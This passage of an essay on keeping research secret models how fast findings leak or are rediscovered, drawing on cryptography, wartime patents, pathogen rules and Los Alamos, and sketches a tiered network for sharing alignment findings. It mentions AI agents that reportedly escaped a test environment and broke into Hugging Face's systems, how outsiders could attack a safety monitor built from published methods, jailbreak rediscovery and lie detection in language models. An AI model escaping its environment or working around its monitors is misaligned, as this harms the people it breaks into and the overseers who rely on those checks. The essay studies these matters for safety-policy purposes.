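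Outsiders had therefore found Ellis's general idea after about six years, Cocks's method after less than four and Williamson's after about two. Ellis's misjudgment should worry anyone who plans to keep a finding closed until outsiders get near it. He had invented the idea and knew what progress Diffie and Hellman had made public, but he couldn't see what they were working on that summer.

GCHQ said nothing in public until December 1997, a month after Ellis died. Diffie accepted its claim to parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. GCHQ's silence had protected only the fact that it invented non-secret encryption first, and even that seems to have leaked. In 1982 Diffie took Ellis to a pub in Cheltenham and asked him outright how he had come to invent it. Ellis replied that Diffie had invented it, and refused to discuss it further.

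### An attack that stayed secret for 16 years

Some secrets last much longer. When IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard, the US government's standard cipher, in about 1974, its team already knew of a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. The cipher mixes the same secret key into both messages, so the key cancels out of the difference between them.

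The attacker then follows that difference through the cipher's scrambling tables, the S-boxes. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) gives an example from one table. For a particular input difference, eight of the 32 possible input pairs produce the same output difference. If all 16 output differences were equally common, only two pairs would produce each one. An attacker can deduce parts of the key by chaining such tendencies through 16 rounds of scrambling. IBM's designers allowed at most eight such pairs in any table and arranged the tables so that an attacker would need more than 100 trillion chosen messages.

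Don Coppersmith, who helped design the Data Encryption Standard (DES) at IBM, explains that the company withheld the reasons for its design after discussions with the NSA. Publishing them would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, an attack that worked against many other ciphers. Some of the ideas behind the attack appeared in a 1988 paper by Bert den Boer, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began to investigate it that year. Sean Murphy published it in 1990. DES itself had been public all along, and outsiders had worked out several of IBM's design rules by studying it.

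A likely reason for the longer wait is that few people outside governments tried to break ciphers in the 1970s, whereas anyone who wanted to connect computers securely ran into the problem of sharing keys. The laser guide star also solved a problem that outsiders badly wanted to solve, and French astronomers published the idea about three years after JASON's secret report. But these examples include only secrets that outsiders rediscovered and insiders later acknowledged. They leave out any that outsiders still haven't matched, so typical waits could be longer.

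### How often two people find the same software flaw

Software flaws provide better numbers, because companies keep records of who reports them. Two studies from 2017 reached very different results.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, examined 207 exploits (working methods of attacking a flaw) that a private group held between 2002 and 2016. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that the chance of someone else independently finding the same flaw was 5.7% within one year and less than 1% within 90 days. Over the whole period, 40% of the flaws became public, and the exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years.

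*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 software flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and found that at least two different parties had reported 12.7% of them. The share was 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser, 14.0% for the Firefox browser and 21.9% for the Android operating system, but only 3.5% for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. In July 2017, *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (Schneier, 2017) had reported an overall range of 15% to 20%. The team lowered its figures that October, after finding that Google's automatic testing had generated many of the Chrome duplicates and that some people had reported the same flaw twice.

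Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. RAND measured how often the public found the same flaws as one skilled group, whose collection was meant to resemble a government's arsenal. Herr and colleagues counted cases in which any two parties, regardless of skill, reported the same flaw to a software maker, so their data probably include more easy-to-find flaws. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for such reports, told them that rediscovery was less common for the most severe flaws (16.9%) than for the next tier (28.1%).

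Each study also has gaps. Herr and colleagues could rarely see a second discovery after the maker released a fix, because people then had little reason to report the flaw. Records of discoveries made before a fix are also incomplete. In 2014 a Google researcher and a Finnish company found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other, after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher. RAND could follow the flaws it studied for longer, but it had accurate dates for only about 127 of them and has not released the data. Neither team could count discoveries by criminals or spy agencies that used a flaw secretly.

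RAND's figures are also hard to reconcile. If flaws became public at a steady rate, an average life of 6.9 years would mean that about 13% became public each year, more than twice the 5.7% RAND measured. In *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Herr and Ablon (2017) acknowledge that the choice of time interval can change the rate significantly. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, an exploit seller estimated from his own experience that the average shelf life of an exploit is closer to one year.

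RAND's question is closer to the one a closed network faces, since the network would also be a skilled group hiding what it knows from everyone else. But RAND's low rate of rediscovery depends on the flaws being hard to find. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the second reports made within a year came in the first month, partly because repairs cut the count short and partly because some flaws are much easier to find than others.

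### Which discoveries have more than one discoverer?

Scientists often make the same discovery independently. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) cites a 1922 list of some 150 cases. Merton, a sociologist, thought that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists and enough researchers turn to the problem. Leaving a discovery unpublished may not stop others from making it. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that the scientist Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished and that others later made them again.

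Merton cautioned that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed, so they can't tell how many researchers it takes to make success likely. If only one or two groups are working on a problem, its solution may be far from inevitable.

A list of famous cases also can't show how common independent discovery is. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure this. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. A study of researchers who work out protein structures found a similar rate of 2.9%. If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is 2% to 3% a year, an idea that its discoverer abandons has a 54% to 67% chance of still being unpublished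 after 20 years.

But important ideas attract more people. The most popular group of proteins drew nearly 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy calculates that if others have a 10% chance of finding an idea each year, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years drops to 12%. Results can stay unknown for much longer if their importance is obvious only afterwards. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked American colleagues about one problem for 20 years. As the Cold War ended, he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

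*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) used citations to test Merton's claim on a large scale. It treated papers as multiple discoveries if each displaced the same earlier work in later citations, and concluded that breakthroughs are usually multiple. The test is loose because two papers can replace the same predecessor with different ideas. The paper also found that the discoveries are not independent of each other, which makes sense if researchers read the same papers and follow the same fashions.

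### Adding rediscovery to the leak formula

The leak formula in the previous section used a total rate of *rN* + *h*, for leaks by members and thefts. Let *m* be the average number of times a year that outsiders make the discovery themselves. If all three causes act independently and at steady rates, the expected secrecy lifetime is:

1 / (*rN* + *h* + *m*)

The table keeps the illustrative values *r* = 0.001 and *h* = 0.05. An *m* of 0.06 roughly matches RAND's one-year figure, and an *m* of 12 means outsiders need a month on average to make the same finding. The lifetimes are averages, so they are longer than the median time to a leak.

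| Rediscovery rate *m* | Lifetime with 50 members | Lifetime with 500 members | Time gained by staying small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 1.8 years | 8.2 years |
| 0.06 | 6.3 years | 1.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 0.2 | 3.3 years | 1.3 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 0.9 years | 0.65 years | 3 months |
| 12 | 30 days | 29 days | 1 day |

When outsiders are far behind, the number of members largely determines how long a secret lasts. When *m* is 1, a network of 50 members would lose about nine in ten of its secrets to rediscovery, and stricter vetting wouldn't prevent those losses. Expanding that network to 500 members would shorten secrecy by only three months.

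The network could even stay closed longer by growing, if it admits groups that are likely to rediscover the finding. Suppose five outside groups each have a rediscovery rate of 0.2 a year, so *m* is 1. The network admits four of them, with ten people each, and each group's computers add 0.01 to the theft rate. The leak rate rises from 0.1 to 0.18 a year, but *m* falls to 0.2, and the expected lifetime rises from 0.9 to 2.6 years. This works only if the new members agree to keep the finding closed when they reach it themselves, which Joliot refused to do in 1939.

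An average can also hide large differences between findings. Suppose outsiders need about a month to match half of a network's findings and about ten years to match the rest. In a network of 50 members, the easy findings would stay secret for 30 days on average and the hard ones for five years. The overall average would be two and a half years, and a network that embargoed every finding for that long would keep most of the easy ones closed long after outsiders had them.

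*m* also depends on what the network does. Herr and colleagues note that people who follow a well-known bug hunter's reports learn where to look for more bugs. Outsiders will also try harder to solve a problem if they know it has a solution, so a network that announces a restricted breakthrough may shorten the time before outsiders find it.

### AI tools and duplicate discoveries

In 2026 AI tools sharply raised the rate of rediscovery for at least one kind of secret, security bugs in software. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, said in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that his team had received two or three reports a week two years earlier. By April 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct. Every day the team also saw two people report the same bug, having found it with the same or slightly different tools. Tarreau said this had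 never happened before.

Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), another kernel developer, wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a repair. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called bugs found with AI "pretty much by definition not secret", according to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*. A draft rule for the kernel's documentation told people to treat any bug they found with AI as public, but to withhold the code that triggers it. If another group matches a finding within a week or so, *m* is about 50, and no choice of members would noticeably change the finding's lifetime.

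These are maintainers' impressions, and they don't show what share of all flaws people find twice. Two experiments tested rediscovery more directly. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) took 95 real flaws found by an AI system that their company, AISLE, had built. They gave ten small, cheap models the files that contained each flaw but no description of it. A blinded AI judge gave credit only if a model identified the same piece of code, cause, attack conditions and consequences.

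The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws with four attempts at each, at a cost of $128. Three inexpensive models found 70 for $66, with 12 attempts at each flaw split among them. All ten models together found 85. Outsiders may therefore not need the discoverer's best model to catch up.

The test pointed the models to the right files, which typically held about 900 lines in total. In real projects, finding those files can be a large part of the work. Given extra background on the code, the median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript programs but only 31% of those in programs written in C, the language of most of the kernel.

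*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) found less overlap between models. It tested whether other models could find six flaws linked to Claude Mythos when told which file to examine. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws are too few to give a reliable rate, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since. But the result suggests that when a finding is made with an exceptional model, outsiders may be unable to make the same finding until they get a comparable model.

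### Which alignment findings would last?

Nobody seems to have measured how often separate groups make the same alignment finding, or how much sooner they do so with AI. As a rough guide, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before. If AI likewise doubled the speed of outsiders' alignment research and raised *m* from 0.5 to 1, the expected lifetime in a network of 50 would fall from 1.7 years to 0.9. The effect would be smaller if members had much better AI tools than outsiders, because they would then make discoveries that outsiders couldn't yet match.

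Outsiders will probably find jailbreaks of public models sooner than they find anything else the network holds. Anyone can test such a model, attackers and defenders both have reasons to look, and AI can do much of the searching. The kernel reports are the closest comparison, so a network should expect outsiders to find many of its jailbreaks within days or weeks. That time is still useful if the developer can fix the weakness quickly.

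Outsiders would probably take longer to find a better training method, because testing one takes expensive computing power that fewer groups can afford. But those groups are competing to find the same improvements, and Clancy expects several people to find important ideas of this kind. One or two years is a reasonable guess, though there is no direct evidence for it. Outsiders may find the same thing sooner if the network's members got the idea by asking a public AI model an obvious question, since others can ask it too.

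Outsiders can't observe a dangerous new ability in a model that exists only inside one company. Once a rival trains a model of similar strength, the rival's safety tests may reveal the same ability within weeks, so the finding will stay secret for about as long as the company keeps its lead.

Details of how one company's private monitor fails could stay secret longest. Outsiders can't examine the monitor, so *m* may be close to zero, and limiting the number of readers would then keep the details secret for years longer. The main exception is a monitor built from published methods. Outsiders could build a similar one, attack it for as long as they like and find weaknesses that the private version shares.

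## What does secrecy cost research?

When a finding stays secret for years, nobody outside can build on it or correct it. The best measurement of this harm comes from patents the US government kept secret during the Second World War. Long secrecy reduced later work on some of these inventions and drove small firms out of the affected fields, but firms that could ask to share their inventions showed no detectable loss. A secret laboratory can also be very productive if its members talk freely to each other, as they did at Los Alamos, although several of them were spies.

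### Wartime patents

Between 1940 and 1945 the US Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on about 11,200 applications, roughly one in 25. In the peak year for each field, the orders covered 71% of cryptography patents and 61% of radar patents. Inventors who disobeyed could lose their patent rights and, from 1941, go to prison for up to two years.

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses citations to measure how often later inventors built on the secret work. Patent examiners cite earlier inventions that closely resemble a new one. Because officials chose important inventions to keep secret, a simple comparison of secret and open patents would hide the damage.

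Gross therefore compared long and short periods of secrecy. Most orders ended together in late 1945, so an invention from 1940 typically stayed secret for years and one from 1945 for only months. For each year, he compared secret patents with patents in the same field that officials had examined but left open. The method works only if officials kept the same standards throughout the war, and Gross found little sign that those standards changed.

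Among firms without government contracts for war research, secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely than open ones to ever be cited. Secret patents from 1945 were 6.4 points more likely, as one would expect of important inventions. Gross takes the difference, about 13 points, as his estimate of how much the longer secrecy reduced a patent's chance of being cited. The longer secrecy mostly affected whether a patent got its first one or two citations, and he found no detectable effect on whether it got many.

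The damage was also temporary. Patents kept secret for less time received more citations from inventions that followed three or four years later, but the gap then faded. Inventors seem to have lost a few years of follow-up work without permanently losing the ideas. Official citation records began only in 1947, so they miss some early follow-up, but Gross got similar results by tracing new technical words through the titles of later patents.

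Longer secrecy had no significant effect in the full sample because firms with war research contracts showed no detectable loss. These contractors could ask permission to show a secret invention to trusted people, such as military suppliers, which made them similar to members of a closed network. Other firms had to work alone. But the contractors also had the government as a customer, so permission to share may explain only part of the difference.

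Secrecy also changed what firms worked on. Among firms without war contracts, Gross's estimates imply that one with 50% of its wartime patent applications in a field made secret was about 16 percentage points less likely to patent anything in that field between 1946 and 1950 than one with 10% made secret, allowing for their pre-war records. The gap was still about 10 points between 1956 and 1960. For small firms, the 1946–1950 gap was about 27 points. Large firms and contractors showed no significant change.

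These firms may have stopped inventing in the field, or they may have kept their inventions as trade secrets. Gross leans towards the first explanation, because small firms reacted most and large firms would find it easier to rely on trade secrets. Congress also made secrecy orders a permanent peacetime power in the early 1950s, which gave firms a reason to avoid the field.

The orders seem to have kept the inventions out of public view. Gross took 1,143 new words from the titles of wartime patents, including nearly 100 from secret ones. The words from secret patents became much more common in other patents and in books only from 1945, when the orders ended. In Du Pont's product catalogues, chemical terms from secret patents were likewise almost absent in 1944 and 1946 but had caught up by 1949. This is good evidence against public leaks, but it would not show whether spies had copied patent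 applications.

### Why officials rarely lifted the orders

Four government agencies reviewed the applications. Any one of them could have an invention made secret, but all four had to agree before the Patent Office lifted the order, which took two to six months. An official at the time described a "natural tendency" to be cautious and leave orders in place. Releasing an invention too early might help the enemy, but officials would probably hear no complaint if they released it too late. In the records of one agency, the government's wartime research office, Gross found 4,837 orders and only 311 that officials had lifted individually.

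The exception was the War Production Board, which in 1944 reviewed the 1,700 applications it had wanted kept secret. By September 1945, nearly all of those secrecy orders had ended.

After the war, release became the default. At a meeting on 30 August 1945, officials gave the agencies 90 days to list the inventions that still needed secrecy. The Patent Office released everything else on 30 November. By the end of the year fewer than 800 secrecy orders remained, most of them on nuclear energy. A closed network that let any member restrict a finding but needed everyone's consent to release it would probably accumulate old secrets, as the wartime system did.

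### The cost of guarding anthrax and Ebola

Rules on dangerous pathogens give a rough idea of the burden of vetting researchers. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, the United States required laboratories to register and guard "select agents", which include anthrax and Ebola. The government also had to check everyone with access to them.

Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, describes a 2010 study by Dias and colleagues of how these laws affected research. They counted papers per million dollars of US funding before and after 2002, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not on the list, for comparison.

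| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not on the list) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues concluded that research on the listed pathogens, including anthrax and Ebola, had become two to five times as expensive. But papers on *Klebsiella*, which was not listed, also became more expensive. If the same general rise affected all three organisms, increases of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola remain unexplained.

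The field also grew. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) reports that the number of papers a year, the number of authors and the arrival of new authors all suggested that research had been stimulated after 2002. The research did not become concentrated in a few large institutions, although many people had expected it to.

Rising funding could explain much of the higher cost per paper. If funding for a pathogen rises tenfold and the number of papers doubles, the average paper costs five times as much. This can happen even if established laboratories are as efficient as before, because newcomers have to build facilities and train staff before they publish. Dias and colleagues couldn't match the money to particular papers. Morse adds that they didn't account for changes in the kind of research, the price of laboratory animals or the growing share of salaries that universities charged to grants. The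 study therefore doesn't show how much of the increase the rules caused.

Researchers' accounts suggest that biosecurity rules delayed their work and diverted research money. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% said they had spent research money on required security upgrades, and more than 20% said the rules affected their collaborations. In 1998, Lisa Hensley, a virologist at a US Army laboratory, needed about a month to get clearance for its most secure rooms. By 2010, newcomers waited six to nine months just to begin training in a less secure room, according to Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. Some researchers said paperwork doubled the length of their projects.

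These rules restrict materials and people more than results. A cleared scientist could usually publish an anthrax paper openly, so the study provides little evidence of how much hiding findings harms research. A closed network would avoid much of the paperwork because it would have no vials to count, but it would still have to vet people and would also lose outside readers.

### How secrecy slows research

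When fewer people read a finding, more of its mistakes survive. If each reader independently has a chance *q* of noticing an error, the chance that at least one of *n* readers notices it is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 1%, 20 readers have an 18% chance of catching the error, 50 have a 39% chance and 500 have a 99% chance.

A network can improve these odds by choosing its readers well. If each reader has a 10% chance of noticing the error, 20 of them together have an 88% chance. JASON works on this principle, and a few outside physicists were enough to find the flaws in the hafnium bomb. But experts who think alike tend to miss the same things. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that outside researchers and ordinary users often see AI models behave in ways that controlled tests don't reveal. Admitting more specialists to a network can't replace those people.

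Secrecy also makes people repeat work. Astronomers in Illinois unknowingly repeated the Pentagon's research on laser guide stars, and AI companies that keep safety techniques secret probably cause similar waste. A closed network would reduce duplication among its members, but outsiders may still spend months on an approach that a member has already ruled out.

Researchers in a closed network get little public credit, which makes recruitment harder. A doctoral student who spends three years on restricted findings has few papers to show when applying for university jobs. Szilard foresaw this problem in 1940 when he asked for a fund for young physicists, and MIRI expected its own secrecy to put off recruits. The growth in pathogen research suggests that money can attract people despite the restrictions. But Morse notes that many newcomers did not stay, although some may have been students who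 changed fields after finishing their degrees.

### Claims that outsiders can't check

A secret result may be wrong, and outsiders often can't find out without access to the evidence. Withholding the botulinum sequence kept outsiders from discovering a false alarm. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that limited access to AI models can lead evaluators to miss a dangerous ability because they can't test the model thoroughly, or to exaggerate one because they lack the context or the time to repeat a test.

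Outside evaluators often have little time. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers suggests at least 20 working days for most outside evaluations, but Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough to run existing tests but usually not to design new ones. Evaluators may also have to take a company's word for its internal results, which is less useful than seeing them. OpenAI, for example, once assured METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's.

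In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what auditors lose when they can't see inside a model. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, how many examples it had and how much of the model it could see.

How much access mattered depended on what the auditors were checking. To estimate whether a model treated two groups differently, they mainly needed more examples and a larger network, because the model's answers already contained the evidence. In another test, a dishonest developer sometimes replied to a question with the model's answer to a different one. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many examples they had, but they improved as they saw more of the model's internal workings.

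The test most relevant to alignment was lie detection in four large language models. The score was the chance that an auditor would rate a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5. Auditors scored 0.90 with 3,000 examples but no view of the model's internal layers, 0.92 with 100 examples and a view of one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 examples and a view of one layer.

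Those scores are inflated because the auditors had trained on the same type of lie. On new types, even auditors with full access and the most examples averaged only 0.67, and more access sometimes made them worse. Deep access therefore doesn't guarantee catching an unfamiliar kind of deception, but there is some evidence that it can reveal a problem outsiders would miss. In an earlier exercise that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with access to a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only send it questions did not.

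Companies can limit what outside investigators see, even after a serious failure. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. These limits make it hard for anyone else to check whether the researchers' conclusions are right.

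Partial disclosure has a similar weakness, because a network that published a finding's conclusion and some of its code might still leave outsiders unable to check it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate scientific research. Code was available for 83% of them, but the random seeds or run records that others need to reproduce a result were available for only 38%.

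### Los Alamos

Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs, opened in the spring of 1943 and tested a plutonium bomb in July 1945. The Army fenced the site, censored the mail and restricted travel. The laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wanted its scientists to discuss their problems freely with each other, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wanted to keep teams apart and tell people only what they needed for their jobs.

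At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer held a weekly colloquium where scientists from every division could hear about the laboratory's main problems. Groves disliked it but let it continue. He kept much tighter control over what the laboratory could exchange with the project's other sites. Edward Condon, the associate director, resigned after about six weeks, largely because of the security policy.

Open discussion probably helped most in 1944. The laboratory had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun, but measurements showed that plutonium from reactors emitted too many stray neutrons for this to work. Within weeks, Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. The new design needed theorists, chemists and explosives experts to work together, and they could start more quickly because many already knew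 about each other's work.

Los Alamos still had some internal barriers. Young soldiers there ran long calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for, until Oppenheimer got permission for the physicist Richard Feynman to tell them. By Feynman's account, the group had finished three problems in the nine months before and finished nine in the three months after, a ninefold increase in speed. Feynman had also just taken over the group, which began running several problems at once, so telling the soldiers the purpose of their work can't account for the whole increase. But he recalled that they invented some of the improvements themselves once they understood it.

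Groves's approach suited the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where tens of thousands of people did routine work without knowing that it was for a bomb, but it created a danger even there. Feynman recalled that a visiting Los Alamos physicist found staff storing uranium solution without knowing that too much in one place could start a chain reaction, because the Army had not told them enough physics. Los Alamos had to send Feynman to explain the risk, and the plant changed its procedures.

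The success of Los Alamos doesn't show that secrecy does little harm to research. The project had many of the world's best physicists, almost unlimited money and a war to motivate them, and it brought in critics such as Niels Bohr from outside. Its physicists could also test their main result by setting off a bomb. Alignment researchers have no test as decisive, because a model may behave well in every situation they thought to try and still fail in another. They therefore depend more on critics who can think of situations they missed.

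### Walls around a group and walls inside it

Groves and Oppenheimer both accepted keeping the laboratory's findings from outsiders, but they disagreed about restricting what scientists inside could share with each other. Keeping findings from the public prevents outside critics from checking them. Restricting sharing among members as well limits what one careless or disloyal person can reveal, but it leaves fewer people to correct a result or combine it with another.

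In a network of 150 people, with the leak and theft rates assumed earlier, a finding that everyone knows has a 63% chance of leaking within five years. If the network is split into five separate teams of 30 and only one team knows the finding, the chance falls to 33%. A spy in one team could also take only that team's findings. But the split reduces the number of pairs of people who can discuss their work from 11,175 to 2,175, a loss of about 80%. Nobody knows in advance which of the lost pairs would have had something useful to say to each other, though most would not.

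The spies at Los Alamos show the limits of restricting what people inside a project can learn. Klaus Fuchs worked on the theory of implosion, so he would have learned the most important secret even under Groves's strictest rules, though he might have learned less about the rest of the laboratory. David Greenglass, a machinist, was not one of the scientists for whom Oppenheimer held the colloquium. He passed on sketches of what he saw while helping to make parts for the implosion bomb.

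Restricting a finding to part of the network hinders research least when few people need it for their own work. The details of how one company's monitor fails may be useful only to the people who repair it and a few others who run similar monitors. But researchers with different skills may all need to understand a better method for detecting deception before they can make it work, as with the implosion bomb in the Manhattan Project.

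## How would a tiered network work, and where could it fail?

A tiered network needs rules for who may read each finding, what they may do with it and when the secrecy ends. Papers from 2026 offer workable versions of most of these rules. The weakest part would be a promise by rival companies not to use shared findings to build stronger models. Nobody could fully check whether they kept it, and the promise itself might break competition law.

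### Three designs from 2026

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes disclosure rules for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to stop researchers from declaring a powerful model safe enough while withholding the evidence. Authors would list each safety claim separately and choose a tier for its evidence. The default tier is public. In the controlled tier, a confidential panel examines the evidence and publishes a short statement on whether it supports the claim. In the restricted tier, not even the panel sees the evidence, and authors may mention the claim only as background, not to argue that a model is safe to release.

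*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* describes four levels of release, from L0 (public) to L3 (delayed release). At L1, authors publish with dangerous details removed, and at L2 they share those details with vetted outsiders. At L3, they announce that a restricted result exists and release it later. For each restriction, a committee signs a form stating who could misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm is, whether milder measures would work, which level applies and when to reconsider. A missing answer is a reason to refuse the restriction.

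Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers a more drastic situation, an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Researchers in sensitive fields would have to submit their results to inspectors before publishing. Scher leaves open which research to ban, so the paper is little help in choosing a tier. But it lists 28 possible mechanisms for enforcing a ban, and several could reveal whether a company is using a method it promised not to use.

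| Design | Levels | Who decides | When secrecy ends | Penalty for breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS proposal | Public, controlled, restricted | Authors choose; reviewers and a panel can overrule them | No set date | A weaker claim or, in bad cases, rejection of the paper |
| *Epistemic Norms* | L0 to L3 | A committee with outside members | The committee sets a date or condition for reconsidering | Refusal of the restriction; public challenge |
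| Scher | Permitted or banned | Inspectors | Not specified | Possibly prison |

None of the papers reports a test of its restriction rules. The NeurIPS and *Epistemic Norms* designs also mostly protect the material behind a published claim, but a closed network would often have to protect the claim itself.

### One finding, from submission to release

Suppose three researchers at a British university find a way to map which parts of a language model are active when it gives a deceptive answer. A monitor can use the map to catch such answers. The map also shows which parts contribute little, and the group cuts the cost of training by 30% by skipping them.

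The group could have registered its plans with the network before starting. Registration might catch some dangerous projects early, but it would have missed the saving because nobody had planned it. Once the group has the result, it can submit the full paper, which lets reviewers judge it properly, or a short description, which exposes less while the tier is undecided. A sensible compromise is to send the description first, with a hash of the full paper. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that the group can later use to prove the file existed on that date, and so establish that it was first, without revealing the contents.

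The network must also decide whether members have to submit their findings. Voluntary submission is easier to agree on, but companies would probably keep their most valuable findings to themselves. If submission is compulsory, the network needs a contract that defines what members owe each other, and company lawyers would read it as narrowly as they could.

Next comes the tier. Starting every finding in the top tier is safer, because the network can open a finding later but can't close one that has spread. The drawback is that temporary secrecy tends to last. A deadline would help: if the committee hasn't completed its form within two weeks, the finding opens to all members. The NeurIPS idea of listing claims separately is useful here, because this finding contains three things of different sensitivity:

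- The fact that such a map can reveal deception. The group could publish this.
- The code for making the map. Teams that run monitors need it, so it belongs in a middle tier.
- The training shortcut. Only people on a short written list should see it.

This split fails if people can work out the shortcut from the code. To test this, the network could give the code to two vetted engineers who haven't heard about the shortcut and ask them to spend a week trying to make training cheaper. If they succeed, the code belongs in the top tier too. The test takes little effort, but two more people may then know the shortcut.

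A single reviewer is faster than a panel and exposes the finding to fewer people, but is easier to fool. Vishwarupe and colleagues would allow one reviewer for routine material but require five to seven for anything that involves deception, cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. The map would need a full panel under that rule. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate 40 to 60 hours of work per submission, so a network with 100 such submissions a year would need 4,000 to 6,000 hours, or two to three full-time reviewers. porby found no enthusiastic volunteers for similar work, so the network would have to pay its reviewers.

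Reviewers also need to be independent. Under the NeurIPS proposal, they step aside if they have written a paper with an author in the past five years or received funding from the author's organisation in the past two. In a field as small as interpretability, this could exclude many of the best judges. The proposal lets company researchers advise the panel without voting, so the panel keeps some of that expertise.

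There are several ways to share the code:

- Sending copies is the most convenient for readers but creates the most places to steal from.
- Letting people read it only on the custodian's computers, as the NeurIPS panel would, leaves a record of who opened what. But it makes the code awkward to use in a real monitor.
- Having the custodian run the code on members' models keeps the method hidden. Companies would then have to give an outsider access to their unreleased models, and few would agree.

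For the map, the custodian could let most readers study the code on its own computers and send copies only to teams ready to build a monitor. Access also can't depend on rank alone. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* points out that an organisation may be willing to show something to a university but not to a rival's employees, however senior.

If only authors can appeal a restriction, there will be few disputes, but nobody will speak for the people it shuts out, such as a company that needs the code to build a monitor. *Epistemic Norms* lets outsiders object too, which is possible because a public log records every restriction. They can argue that the restriction is too broad, that the committee wasn't independent or that the date for reconsidering has passed. A new committee then decides, and at least half its members must have had no part in the original decision.

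The network must say whether that decision is binding. The NSA's appeal panel could only advise, so a serious dispute could remain unresolved. A binding decision would settle the dispute, but many universities won't let an outside body veto their researchers' papers. The network could make appeals binding for a limited time, such as a year, after which authors could publish even if the committee still objected.

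The embargo should reflect how long the secret is likely to last. Suppose 30 people in four organisations know the shortcut, the leak and theft rates are the illustrative ones used earlier, and outsiders would need about 17 months on average to find it themselves. The secrecy lifetime formula gives a 68% chance that the shortcut is still secret after six months, 46% after a year and 21% after two years, by which time outsiders would probably already have it. A six-month embargo that the committee can renew once would therefore be reasonable.

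If the embargo has a fixed end date, doctoral students know when they can publish. A condition, such as waiting until members have improved their monitors, ties the embargo more closely to the danger but may never be met. The embargo could end at whichever comes first. Release should be automatic unless a majority of the panel gives written reasons for delay, because a rule requiring everyone's consent to release kept wartime patents secret for longer than necessary. When the embargo ends, the group publishes the full paper with its original submission date.

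Suppose a company outside the network announces an unusually cheap model after five months and describes a similar shortcut. At the rates above, independent rediscovery is ten times as likely as a leak or theft, so the network shouldn't begin by accusing a member. The custodian could check who had opened the file. It could also give each organisation a copy with slightly different wording and examples, so that copied text would reveal its source, as the markers in Microsoft's leaked code did. These differences wouldn't identify someone who had explained the idea in conversation.

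Suspending everyone's access would limit further damage but also stop the research. A quiet investigation would let work continue but give a guilty member time to take more material. For this finding, suspending access would achieve little because the shortcut has already leaked. The network should instead consider releasing the map's code early, since the main reason for restricting it no longer applies and more developers could use it to detect deception.

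### How authors could game the tiers

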